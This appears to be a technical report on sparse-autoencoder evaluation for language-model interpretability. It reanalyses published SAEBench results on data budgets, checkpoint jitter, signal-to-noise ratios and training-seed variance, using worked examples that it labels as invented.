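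In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations, and scored them with SAEBench. The smaller training sets were random samples of 1%, 5% or 10% of the language model's activations. The SAEs were trained separately and are not checkpoints of one run. The table shows how scores changed between 5 million and 500 million activations for SAEs trained on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. SCR uses the top 20 latents, sparse probing uses one latent, and a lower absorption rate is better.

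| SAE and target L0 | SCR | Sparse probing | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 80 | 0.282 → 0.180 | 0.703 → 0.669 | 0.026 → 0.120 |
| BatchTopK, 160 | 0.273 → −0.012 | 0.738 → 0.646 | 0.053 → 0.129 |
| JumpReLU, 80 | 0.336 → 0.206 | 0.652 → 0.672 | 0.010 → 0.167 |
| JumpReLU, 160 | 0.301 → 0.158 | 0.723 → 0.624 | 0.029 → 0.059 |
| Matryoshka, 80 | 0.290 → 0.372 | 0.662 → 0.705 | 0.018 → 0.026 |
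| Matryoshka, 160 | 0.334 → 0.323 | 0.716 → 0.689 | 0.095 → 0.021 |

On all four BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, absorption went up and SCR fell by 0.10 to 0.29. On the Matryoshka SAEs, absorption stayed low and SCR rose or barely moved. Chanin found the same split between designs on a different language model. Sparse probing scores also fell on three of the four BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, as one would expect if single latents were covering their concepts less completely.

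Six SAEs on one language model can't settle the matter, and some evidence points the other way. On Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate of ReLU SAEs was 0.098 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, yet their SCR scores hardly changed. Absorption also does little to explain TPP, which declines at large top-N on Matryoshka SAEs too. Feature splitting fits TPP even less well. If a concept had split into many latents, switching off two or five of them should have less effect than before, but TPP rises in those cases.

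Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after switching off latents, so any part of a concept that the SAE fails to reconstruct remains after the intervention. That part should shrink as reconstruction improves, which should raise both TPP and SCR over the run. This makes the TPP declines more puzzling.

Two experiments would help, and both need fairly little compute. One is to run SAEBench's absorption metric, which Chanin left out, on the checkpoints he has published. If absorption explains the SCR decline, it should rise in the BatchTopK runs over the same stretch of training and stay low in the Matryoshka runs. The other is to save checkpoints while training SAEs on artificial data with a known dictionary, and see whether their true quality rises with the number of tokens. Chanin's audit doesn't test this because he trained all his artificial-data SAEs for the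 same length of time, but each takes only 20 to 30 minutes to train on an H100.

Until someone does this, a falling score is weaker evidence against SCR than Chanin suggests. It counts against using SCR as a measure of overall quality, since the same SAEs were improving on most other metrics. But SCR could still be correctly detecting one thing that gets worse.

### When more data leaves the score flat

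Most scores in Ghosh and colleagues' paper neither rise nor fall consistently during training. The researchers describe SCR, autointerp and RAVEL as non-monotonic, meaning an SAE trained on 25 million tokens may score higher than both a 5-million-token and a 500-million-token SAE, or lower than both. TPP and sparse probing scores change little.

They tested this by pairing each small-budget SAE on Gemma-2-2B with the 500-million-token SAE that had the same design, dictionary size and sparsity setting, and running a paired t-test on the differences in score. The table shows the average score at 500 million tokens minus the average at the smaller budget, with the p-value in brackets. "Freedom from absorption" is one minus the absorption rate, so a positive number always means the average score was better with more data.

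| Metric | ReLU, 5M | ReLU, 50M | BatchTopK, 5M | BatchTopK, 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | +0.005 (<0.001) | +0.002 (0.014) | +0.007 (0.006) | +0.002 (0.092) |
| Sparse probing | +0.018 (0.008) | +0.004 (0.363) | −0.022 (0.355) | −0.006 (0.769) |
| Freedom from absorption | −0.098 (<0.001) | −0.030 (<0.001) | −0.032 (0.516) | −0.055 (0.135) |
| Autointerp | +0.020 (<0.001) | +0.006 (0.085) | +0.032 (0.039) | +0.003 (0.734) |
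| SCR | +0.007 (0.287) | +0.003 (0.454) | −0.055 (0.173) | −0.034 (0.133) |
| TPP | +0.001 (0.016) | 0.000 (0.616) | −0.023 (0.080) | −0.018 (0.225) |
| RAVEL | +0.016 (0.123) | +0.005 (0.555) | +0.024 (0.006) | +0.009 (0.231) |
| Unlearning | +0.009 (0.602) | −0.008 (0.418) | +0.060 (0.076) | +0.047 (0.005) |

Of the 48 tests, including those at the 25-million-token budget, 17 have p-values below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. Fourteen of the 17 favour the 500-million-token SAE, and the other three are all absorption tests on ReLU SAEs. So more data usually helps, but by so little that a single evaluation would often fail to detect it. The sparse probing gain of 0.018 on ReLU SAEs, for example, is about half the smallest difference that a single pair of evaluations can establish. By 50 million tokens, only three of the 16 tests still show a difference.

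The BatchTopK columns are much weaker evidence of flatness than the ReLU columns because they include only four pairs, from two sparsity levels at two dictionary sizes. The SCR difference of −0.055 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to +0.04, which is compatible with either a large decline or no change.

Ghosh and colleagues also leave it somewhat unclear what differs between the budgets. They say they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed. It is hard to see how both can be true, because at their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. The comparison is close to one between short and long training runs if the small-budget SAEs took a hundredth of the steps, but it is about the variety of the data if all the SAEs took the same number.

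### Matched features keep rising

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the SAEs latent by latent. They paired each latent in a small-budget SAE with one in the 500-million-token SAE, using the Hungarian method, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as strictly matched if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (1 means the directions are identical).

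For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of features were strictly matched at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the share rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. The share also rose for both designs on Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. So the dictionaries were still changing a lot over budgets where many benchmark scores barely moved.

The matching percentage doesn't show whether the SAEs improved, so it can't show that the benchmarks missed an improvement. It measures closeness to the SAE at 500 million tokens, where it would be 100% by definition, and it should rise along the way whether that later SAE is better, worse or merely different. The SAEs may also have started from the same initial weights, since two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries (latent 2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). In that case, part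 of the match was there before training began. SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their features even after full-length runs, so a match with one reference SAE can't be the standard of quality.

### Insensitive metric or equally good SAEs?

A flat score could mean that the metric is too insensitive to detect improvements in the SAE. It could also mean that the SAEs are equally good at that task. Professions and languages are common subjects in web text, so an SAE might learn to represent them within 5 million tokens and spend the rest of its training on rarer concepts. Identical scores on a profession task at every training budget would then be accurate, but the task would be a poor measure of the whole dictionary.

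One way to tell these apart is to check whether the metric responds to some other difference between SAEs of the same kind. Ghosh and colleagues provide such a check, though they don't present it as one. They trained SAEs on random samples of activations and also on activations chosen by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected and so favours large, unusual ones. For ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million tokens, SCR was 0.064 lower with farthest-point sampling than with random sampling (p < 0.001). Increasing the random sample from 5 million to 500 million tokens changed SCR by only 0.007.

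Sparsity doesn't seem to be responsible for this. In one setting with 16,000 latents, the SAE trained on 5 million farthest-point activations had an L0 of 1,299 and an SCR of 0.194. The SAE trained on all 500 million had almost the same L0, 1,290, but a higher SCR, 0.268. SCR can therefore distinguish between ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Its flat scores across budgets are more likely to mean that these SAEs are about equally good at the task, or that improvements and new faults cancel out, than that the metric is insensitive. For unlearning, none of the six comparisons between the sampling methods was significant, so its mostly flat scores could easily come from an insensitive metric.

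This check only shows that a metric can detect a fairly large difference. A more direct test would sort the 113 sae-probes tasks by how often their concepts occur in the training text. If the SAEs learn common concepts early, scores on tasks with common concepts should level off quickly while scores on tasks with rare ones keep rising. If both level off together, and the classifiers still have room to improve, an insensitive metric becomes the better explanation.

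Researchers could also test the latents behind a score. For the dentist task, they could compare how well the latents that the classifier uses at 5 million tokens and those it uses at 500 million separate dentists from other people in a much larger sample of biographies. If the later set did clearly better while the benchmark score stayed flat, that would show that the metric failed to register an improvement.

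## Comparing the gap between models with the jitter between checkpoints

A score can improve through training and still be a poor way to choose between SAEs. If it varies between checkpoints by more than the SAEs differ, which SAE scores best depends on which checkpoint a researcher evaluates. Chanin measures this risk with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which divides the spread between SAEs by the jitter. Jitter is a score's movement from checkpoint to checkpoint after removing its overall trend. At a ratio of 1, the SAEs differ by about as much as a single SAE's score jitters. He considers a ratio of 2 or more comfortable.

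### Calculating the ratio

1. Drop the checkpoints from the warm-up (the first 100 million tokens) and average each SAE's remaining scores.
2. Take the standard deviation of those averages. This is the signal.
3. Fit a quadratic curve to each SAE's scores over training and subtract it, which leaves the residuals.
4. Pool the residuals from all the SAEs and take their standard deviation. This is the noise, and the SNR is the signal divided by it.

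Here are some invented scores for four SAEs at five evenly spaced checkpoints after the warm-up:

| SAE | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.720 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | 0.694 | 0.703 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.704 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | 0.716 | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.724 |

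The four averages differ from their overall mean of 0.712 by −0.012, +0.008, −0.008 and +0.012, so the signal is

√((0.012² + 0.008² + 0.008² + 0.012²) / 3) ≈ 0.0118

For the first SAE, the best-fitting quadratic passes through 0.690, 0.697, 0.702, 0.705 and 0.706. The residuals are 0, −0.002, +0.006, −0.006 and +0.002. The other three SAEs have residuals of similar size, and the root mean square of all 20 is 0.004. The SNR is therefore 0.0118 / 0.004 ≈ 2.9.

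Without step 3, steady improvement would count as noise. The standard deviation within runs would be 0.0067 instead of 0.004, and the ratio would drop to 1.8, which would penalise the metric for tracking training. (With only five checkpoints, the quadratic also absorbs a good deal of the real jitter. With the 24 checkpoints per run in Chanin's panel, this hardly matters.)

A quadratic can't fit every real change, though. The learning rate in these runs starts to fall at 1.2 billion tokens, and if a score bends sharply at that point, some of the bend will count as jitter. Subtracting the trend also means that a score that falls throughout training can have as high an SNR as one that rises.

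*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio for language-model benchmarks, but defines signal as the largest gap between any two models.

### Results on the four-SAE panel

Chanin calculated the ratio for every metric on his cross-architecture panel (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at k = 50 and k = 100). The table includes MSE and three other reconstruction scores. Explained variance is rescaled MSE, and the two "preservation" scores measure how well the language model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's output replaces the original activations.

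| Metric | SNR |
|---|---|
| MSE and explained variance | 14.2 |
| Preservation of predicted probabilities (KL) | 10.4 |
| Preservation of prediction loss (CE) | 8.4 |
| sae-probes, 1 to 16 latents | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, top-2 to top-20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, top-50 and top-100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Sparse probing, 10 latents | 2.8 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
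| SCR, top-50 to top-500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, top-5, top-10 and top-500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.7 |

This order is quite different from the order by reseed noise. Autointerp has much less reseed noise than SCR top-10, yet SCR top-10 has about twice the SNR. This is probably because the designs have similar autointerp scores but differ much more on SCR, where Karvonen and colleagues found a large lead for Matryoshka.

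RAVEL's disentangle score separates the SAEs better than either its cause or isolation score. This is probably because disentangle averages the other two, and their changes between checkpoints partly cancel out, as they do under reseeding.

A high ratio doesn't make a metric valid. TPP top-50, TPP top-100 and SCR top-10 all have ratios of at least 3, even though their scores fall as some or all of the SAEs train. These metrics measure something that differs consistently between the SAEs but doesn't improve with more training.

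### Is a low ratio a coin flip?

Chanin writes that picking a winner from one checkpoint is "roughly a coin flip" for metrics with a ratio of 2 or less. He doesn't show how he calculated this, so the calculation below is this report's own.

Let S be the standard deviation of the SAEs' true scores and σ the jitter, and assume that the jitter is normally distributed and independent between SAEs. The typical gap between two SAEs in the panel (the root mean square over all pairs) is √2 × S. A researcher who scores both SAEs at one checkpoint measures the gap plus noise from both scores, and that noise has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The probability of ordering the pair correctly is therefore

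P = Φ(√2 S / √2 σ) = Φ(S / σ) = Φ(SNR)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. For a typical pair, this gives 84% at a ratio of 1 and 98% at a ratio of 2.

Many comparisons are harder than that. If the four SAEs are evenly spaced, neighbours are only 0.77 × S apart, and the probability of ordering two neighbours correctly falls to Φ(0.55 × SNR). Choosing the best of all four is harder still at low ratios, because any of the other three could come out on top by luck. This table assumes even spacing for the last two columns:

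| SNR | Metric with this ratio | Typical pair in order | Neighbours in order | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | RAVEL isolation | 76% | 65% | 54% |
| 1.0 | RAVEL cause | 84% | 71% | 64% |
| 1.8 | Autointerp | 96% | 84% | 83% |
| 2.0 | (Chanin's comfortable level) | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| 3.5 | SCR at small top-N | over 99% | 97% | 97% |
| – | Pure guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

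Calling these benchmarks a coin flip is therefore too harsh, especially for autointerp, where choosing the SAE with the highest score would find the best one in this panel about five times in six. The description is closer to the truth for RAVEL isolation, where the same method would give the wrong SAE nearly half the time. Whatever the SNR, ranking two SAEs with almost the same true score is still a coin flip, because the SNR describes the panel as a whole.

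The ratio can also be too high, because it treats each SAE's average as its true score. Chanin trained each of these four variants only once, so a lucky initialisation would count as signal. The percentages are for ordering these particular SAEs, and the chance of ordering their designs correctly is probably lower. The jitter may also leave out some of the benchmark's own noise. If Chanin kept SAEBench's default seed, texts that happened to suit Matryoshka would raise its score at every checkpoint without adding jitter.

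Chanin describes the jitter on this panel as a lower bound on the metric's noise, because each variant was trained only once. But he also says the jitter includes some real changes in SAE quality, which would make it an overestimate of the noise, so the true noise could be higher or lower than his estimate.

### Why MSE comes out so far ahead

MSE has more than twice the SNR of sae-probes, both because it barely fluctuates between checkpoints and because the choice of SAEs guaranteed some of the spread in MSE before training began. Half of the panel keeps 100 latents active per token and half keeps 50, and an SAE with twice as many active latents can reconstruct its input more accurately whether or not those latents match real concepts.

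In the invented scores, raising k from 50 to 100 adds 0.020 to the average score of either design, while switching from BatchTopK to Matryoshka adds 0.004. If the panel contained only the two SAEs with k = 50, the signal would be 0.004 / √2 ≈ 0.0028 and the SNR would fall from 2.9 to 0.7. The full panel's SNR makes the metric look good at separating SAEs, but a researcher using it to choose between the designs at one checkpoint would be right only 76% of the time. Chanin doesn't report how much of MSE's 14.2 comes from k.

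Reconstruction error can fall as more latents become active, even while the features get worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model with 32 known features, 22 of them well represented in its activations, and varied the penalty on latent activity. As the average number of active latents rose from 7.9 to 14.7, reconstruction error fell from 0.0052 to 0.0031, but the share of well-represented features that closely matched a latent fell from 0.27 to 0.15. The exact shares are uncertain, with three seeds per setting and standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07, but there is no sign that the lower error came from better features.

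Sparsity affects the other metrics too. Karvonen and colleagues say that many SAEBench scores correlate strongly with it. In their results, a higher L0 improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP, while a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that a higher L0 on GPT-2 small made explanations based on token patterns worse but improved probing. Some of TPP's ratio of 3.0–3.9 at top-50 and top-100 may therefore also reflect k.

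A metric may still be right to separate k = 50 from k = 100, because k can affect real quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that SAEs with too low an L0 mix correlated concepts into the same latent. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at many values of k and found that performance on the sae-probes tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200. On layer 12, the layer used in Chanin's panel, the average overlap between latents' directions was also lowest at around 200. On toy data, this overlap is smallest at the correct L0. If the correct L0 for layer 12 is around 200, both values of k in the panel are too low, and the k = 100 SAEs really are better. Separating them would then count in favor of sae-probes. It would count less in favor of MSE, because reconstruction generally keeps improving as L0 rises, even past the point where probing gets worse.

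### A panel with matched sparsity

Researchers could remove the confound by training several designs at the same L0 and calculating the SNR from those SAEs alone. They would need to repeat this at other L0 values and report a separate ratio for each, because a design may do well at an L0 of 50 and badly at 150. This possible variation is another reason to test designs at several sparsity levels, as Karvonen and colleagues advise. They suggest L0 values between 20 and 200.

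Setting the same k doesn't guarantee exactly the same L0. A trained BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold, so its L0 on the benchmark's texts can differ from k, and researchers should measure it. Designs that penalise activity have no k to set, so researchers would have to train SAEs with several penalties and either pick the one closest to the target L0 or interpolate between the scores of the two SAEs on either side of it.

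Chanin could do a rough version of this calculation without training anything new, by splitting his four SAEs into the two with k = 50 and the two with k = 100. A ratio based on two SAEs would be very uncertain, but a large fall in MSE's SNR would show that k explains much of MSE's lead. The difference in k is unlikely to explain all of it, because reconstruction scores still separate the variants best in his Matryoshka panel, where every SAE has k = 100.

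Matched sparsity would make the ratios fairer, but MSE would still be a poor guide to quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs with the same L0 of 5 on toy data in which 11 features are active on average. One had the correct directions built in, and the other learned its own. The correct SAE had an MSE of 4.88, because with only five latents active it had to leave out more than half of the active features. The trained SAE reached 2.73 by mixing correlated features into each latent. The gap in MSE between the two would be easy to detect, but it would rank the wrong SAE first.

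## Separating the effect of a design from the luck of the training seed

The four SAEs in the cross-architecture panel come from one training run each, so part of any gap between them may be due to the training seed. Measuring how much requires training each design more than once. Chanin did this on his Matryoshka panel, which has four variants that differ only in n, the number of inner dictionaries drawn at each training step. Each variant was trained with three different seeds. If a metric responds to the design, the three runs with n = 1 should score alike and differ from the three with n = 4. If the runs with n = 1 differ from each other as much as they differ from runs with other values of n, one run per variant isn't enough to tell which n is better.

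### Three sources of variance

Each of the twelve runs has nine checkpoints after the warm-up cut, which gives 108 scores per metric. Call the score of variant v, seed s and checkpoint t x(v, s, t). Chanin splits the variance of these scores into three components:

V_variant = Var_v( mean over s and t of x )

V_seed = mean_v( Var_s( mean over t of x ) )

V_checkpoint = mean_v,s( Var_t( x ) )

The first is the variance between the four variants' overall averages. For the second, he averages each run over its nine checkpoints, takes the variance between the three runs of a variant, and averages the result over the four variants. The third is the variance between checkpoints within a run, averaged over all twelve runs. Dividing each component by the sum of the three gives its share. These are the shares for 13 of the 34 scores he analysed:

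| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living latents | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| MSE | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Preservation of predicted probabilities (KL) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
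| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SCR top-20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TPP top-2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

"Living latents" is the fraction of latents that ever fire.

Chanin treats a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric can distinguish the variants. Seven of the 34 scores exceed that threshold: living latents, MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between x and x̂, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. Twelve more fall between 0.10 and 0.20, which he calls weak evidence, and the other fifteen are below 0.10.

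Seven is a generous count because explained variance is MSE on another scale and cosine similarity is closely related to both. Reconstruction should also separate the variants, given the training loss. With n = 1, the full dictionary's error is one of two terms in the loss, and with n = 4 it is usually one of five, so a higher n puts less weight on the error that MSE measures. On every seed, MSE ranks the variants in the order the loss alone would predict, with n = 1 first, then 2, 3 and 4.

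The checkpoint share here includes each run's trend over training, which Chanin removed before calculating the SNR on the other panel. A score that improves a lot during training therefore has a large checkpoint share, which lowers its variant share. This probably explains why KL looks so weak in the table.

### Which variant wins on each seed

On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant scores best for each of the three seeds. The nine include SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, the settings Chanin treats as canonical, and sparse probing with one latent. A researcher who trained each variant once and chose by one of these scores could have recommended any of three variants, depending on the seed.

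Chance alone would produce this fairly often. If each seed's winner were drawn at random from the four variants, the probability of three different winners would be (4 × 3 × 2) / 4³ = 24/64, or about 38%. Chanin also notes that chance could explain such results, and treats the count as an illustration. If all 34 scores were unrelated to the variant, we would expect about 13 to have three different winners, slightly more than the nine observed.

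The scores that have the same winner on all three seeds are more informative. If the winners were picked at random, about two of the 34 scores (one in 16) would do this, but nine do, though Chanin's text and table differ on one of them. The winner is n = 1 for KL, RAVEL isolation, TPP top-500, MSE and the other reconstruction scores, and n = 2 for sae-probes at k = 5.

Picking a winner ignores the order of the other three variants, so Chanin also compared full rankings. For each pair of seeds, he calculated the Spearman correlation between their rankings (1 is the same order, −1 is the reverse), then averaged the three results. MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity and living latents all average 1.00, meaning that each ranked the variants in the same order for all three seeds. Three random rankings of four variants would be identical once in 576 times. KL and TPP top-500 average 0.87,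 and chance would produce agreement at least that strong about 2% of the time by the Friedman test. Both sae-probes scores that passed the 0.20 threshold average 0.67, for which the figure is about 5%.

RAVEL disentangle is an exception because it passed the 0.20 threshold even though its average correlation is only 0.20 and its top-ranked variant changes with the seed. KL and TPP top-500 both failed the threshold but rank the variants more consistently than sae-probes does, so either the rankings or the threshold must be misleading.

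### Where the 0.20 threshold comes from

The problem is mostly with the threshold. Chanin obtained it by simulating 5,000 panels of pure noise, each with four variants, three seeds and nine checkpoints, and calculating the variant share for each panel. The variant share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of the simulations, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in less than 0.1%.

This simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, so the nine checkpoints of a run count as nine separate pieces of evidence about the variant. But if a run starts with lucky initial weights, all nine of its checkpoints may score high, and adding more checkpoints from that run won't average out the luck.

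If the scores were independent, averaging nine checkpoints would cut the noise variance to a ninth, so the seed component should be about a ninth of the checkpoint component. Chanin's shares are close to that ratio for sae-probes at k = 1, at 0.08 against 0.65. For sparse probing with one latent they are 0.71 against 0.24, which makes the seed component about 27 times the expected size.

Consider the opposite extreme, where all the noise comes from the training seed and the metric ignores the variant. Suppose the variance between runs is 1. Each variant's average is based on three runs, so luck alone gives the variant averages a variance of about 1/3. The variant share would then typically be

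(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4

A metric that couldn't distinguish the variants at all would exceed 0.20 in about 55% of such panels, instead of in fewer than 0.1%.

Real metrics fall between the two extremes. SCR top-20 is near the bad end, with a seed share of 0.68. If n made no difference to the score, seed noise alone should give it a variant share of about 0.68/3 ≈ 0.23. Its actual share is lower, at 0.15, yet this counts as weak evidence under Chanin's thresholds that the metric separates the variants.

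He says the set of metrics above 0.20 is robust under bootstrapping, which means recalculating the shares on resampled data. This tests whether the shares would stay above 0.20, but not whether 0.20 is the right threshold.

### Repeating the test with runs as the unit

The usual remedy is to treat each training run as one observation. Average its nine checkpoints into a single score, which leaves twelve scores per metric, and compare the variance between variants with the variance between runs of the same variant. This is a one-way analysis of variance, and its test statistic can be calculated from the published shares:

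F = 3 × variant share / seed share

The 3 in the formula is the number of seeds. If the variants are equally good, F should be around 1, because their averages differ only through seed noise. With four variants and twelve runs, F has 3 and 8 degrees of freedom and would exceed 4.07 by chance 5% of the time. The formula leaves out the checkpoint share, so it no longer penalizes scores with a strong trend.

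For sae-probes at k = 1, F = 3 × 0.27 / 0.08 ≈ 10. The table lists F for the other metrics, next to the average rank correlation between seeds. The F values are this report's calculations, not Chanin's.

| Metric | F | Rank correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Living latents | over 400 | 1.00 |
| MSE | over 200 | 1.00 |
| TPP top-500 | about 15 | 0.87 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| KL | 9 | 0.87 |
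| sae-probes, k = 5 | 8 | 0.67 |
| TPP top-2 | 6.4 | 0.73 |
| Autointerp | 4.4 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| TPP top-10 | 2.3 | −0.20 |
| RAVEL isolation | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| SCR top-20 | 0.7 | −0.33 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.2 | −0.33 |

RAVEL disentangle no longer qualifies, while KL and TPP top-500 now do. This new list fits the rankings much better than the one from the 0.20 threshold did. Both calculations use the same twelve runs, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation, but the rankings don't depend on how the noise is modeled.

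TPP top-2 and autointerp also pass, though less convincingly. The published shares are rounded to two decimals, so the unrounded F for autointerp could be anywhere from 4.0 to 4.7. The F for preserving prediction loss (CE) is 4.0, just below the threshold, but the unrounded value could equally be above it. Rounding affects TPP top-500 most, because its seed share of 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015. Its F could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 33, but it passes across that whole range.

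With 34 tests at the 5% level, one or two metrics should pass by luck. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the results that pass, leaves eight metrics: MSE, explained variance, cosine similarity, living latents, KL, TPP top-500 and the two sae-probes scores. TPP top-2 narrowly misses. A stricter correction, designed to avoid even one false positive, would also remove KL and the sae-probes scores.

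The sae-probes result is less reliable than the F values at k = 1 and k = 5 suggest. Chanin ran the metric at five values of k, and at the other three, k = 2, 10 and 16, F is only 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4. At k = 2 the seed share is 0.34, about four times as high as at k = 1 or k = 5. Three seeds per variant probably give a poor estimate of seed noise, and the results at k = 1 and k = 5 were probably somewhat lucky, since there is no obvious reason why a classifier with two latents should be so much more sensitive to the seed than one with one or five.

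A metric that fails the test may still depend on the design. If the variants' true scores varied as much as the runs of a single variant do, this panel would produce an F above 4.07 only about 43% of the time. Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take about eight seeds per variant. RAVEL disentangle may well have a real difference between variants that the test missed. Subtracting the expected seed noise from its variant share leaves 0.25 − 0.26/3 ≈ 0.16, which suggests that one run per variant, averaged over nine checkpoints, would put a typical pair in the right order about 79% of the time. For SCR top-10, the same subtraction gives a negative number, so there is no sign of a difference between variants.

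The F test may also miss real differences between the variants because it ignores that all four used the same three seeds (0, 1 and 2). If a seed tends to help or hurt every variant alike, comparing variants within that seed cancels the effect, but the F test counts it as noise. This could explain RAVEL isolation, where n = 1 does best on every seed although F is only 1.5. Comparing the variants within each seed would settle whether it does, but that test needs the individual run averages instead of the shares.

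### A consistent score that gets worse with training

TPP top-500 does as well on these tests as any score except living latents and the ones that directly measure reconstruction. The n = 1 variant scores highest on all three seeds, the full order of variants is nearly the same across seeds, and F is about 15. But TPP top-500 falls as SAEs train, so a researcher who used it to choose a checkpoint would choose an early one.

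The decline is probably also why Chanin's threshold missed it. A steady fall over the run counts as variance between checkpoints, which makes up 94% of this metric's variance. The variants all fall together, so the gaps between them stay consistent even though they are small compared with the fall.

Chanin reads the winner as the variant that has degraded least, but the explanation may be simpler. The proportion of living latents and the reconstruction error also differ consistently with n, and both favour n = 1. TPP top-500 could be responding to one of these, or to some other side effect of n that has little to do with how well the SAE separates concepts. Training more seeds wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would only make the same ranking more certain.

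### Why the seed makes a difference

The seed can matter this much because two runs with the same design and the same amount of training can reconstruct activations about equally well with quite different dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose isolated the effect of the seed by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random initial weights. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents under the strict test of encoder and decoder directions that Ghosh and colleagues also used. After training seven more SAEs, they found that about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

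Many of these unshared latents appear to be meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 at predicting when it would fire, compared with an average of 0.72 for all latents. The closest match in the second run was an unrelated latent that fires on fragments inside longer words. A benchmark task about legal citations could therefore favour the first SAE only because of its initial weights.

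The overlap also depends on the design. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs with a higher k, and higher for longer training runs and for ReLU SAEs. So the seed noise measured on one panel may not apply to another. Chanin's panel used only 300 million training tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but these SAEs were half as wide and were trained on a different part of a different model, and features were matched by decoder direction alone. The rate also varied widely between features,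 with about 52% reappearing in at least 95% of the runs and about 10% in at most 5%.

The directions of the unstable 10% of features are confined to fewer dimensions than those of stable features, and the space they span in one run is a good approximation of the space they span in another. So these features aren't random noise, but different ways of dividing up roughly the same space. Similarly, two perpendicular arrows on a sheet of paper can describe any point on it, and they still can after both are rotated by 30 degrees.

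Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could cause instability by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with the last 20 features confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the first 80 features almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the mechanism can cause instability, but the researchers say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

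More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a sample of the data will converge on the same features as one trained on all of it as the sample grows, but only if the training loss has a single best dictionary, among other conditions. If several ways of dividing up a region work about equally well, there is no reason for the runs to converge.

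This fits Chanin's seed shares quite well. MSE and KL have seed shares of 0.00 and 0.04, and both depend on the SAE's whole output, which barely changes if a run divides a region differently. The shares are much higher for sparse probing with one latent (0.71) and SCR top-2 (0.70), which depend on whether a concept happens to have its own latent. The share for sparse probing falls to 0.45 with ten latents, which is expected if the extra latents can pick up a concept that one run has split. The seed share of sae-probes at k = 1 is probably low because it uses 113 datasets, and a run that is unlucky on one concept may be lucky on another.

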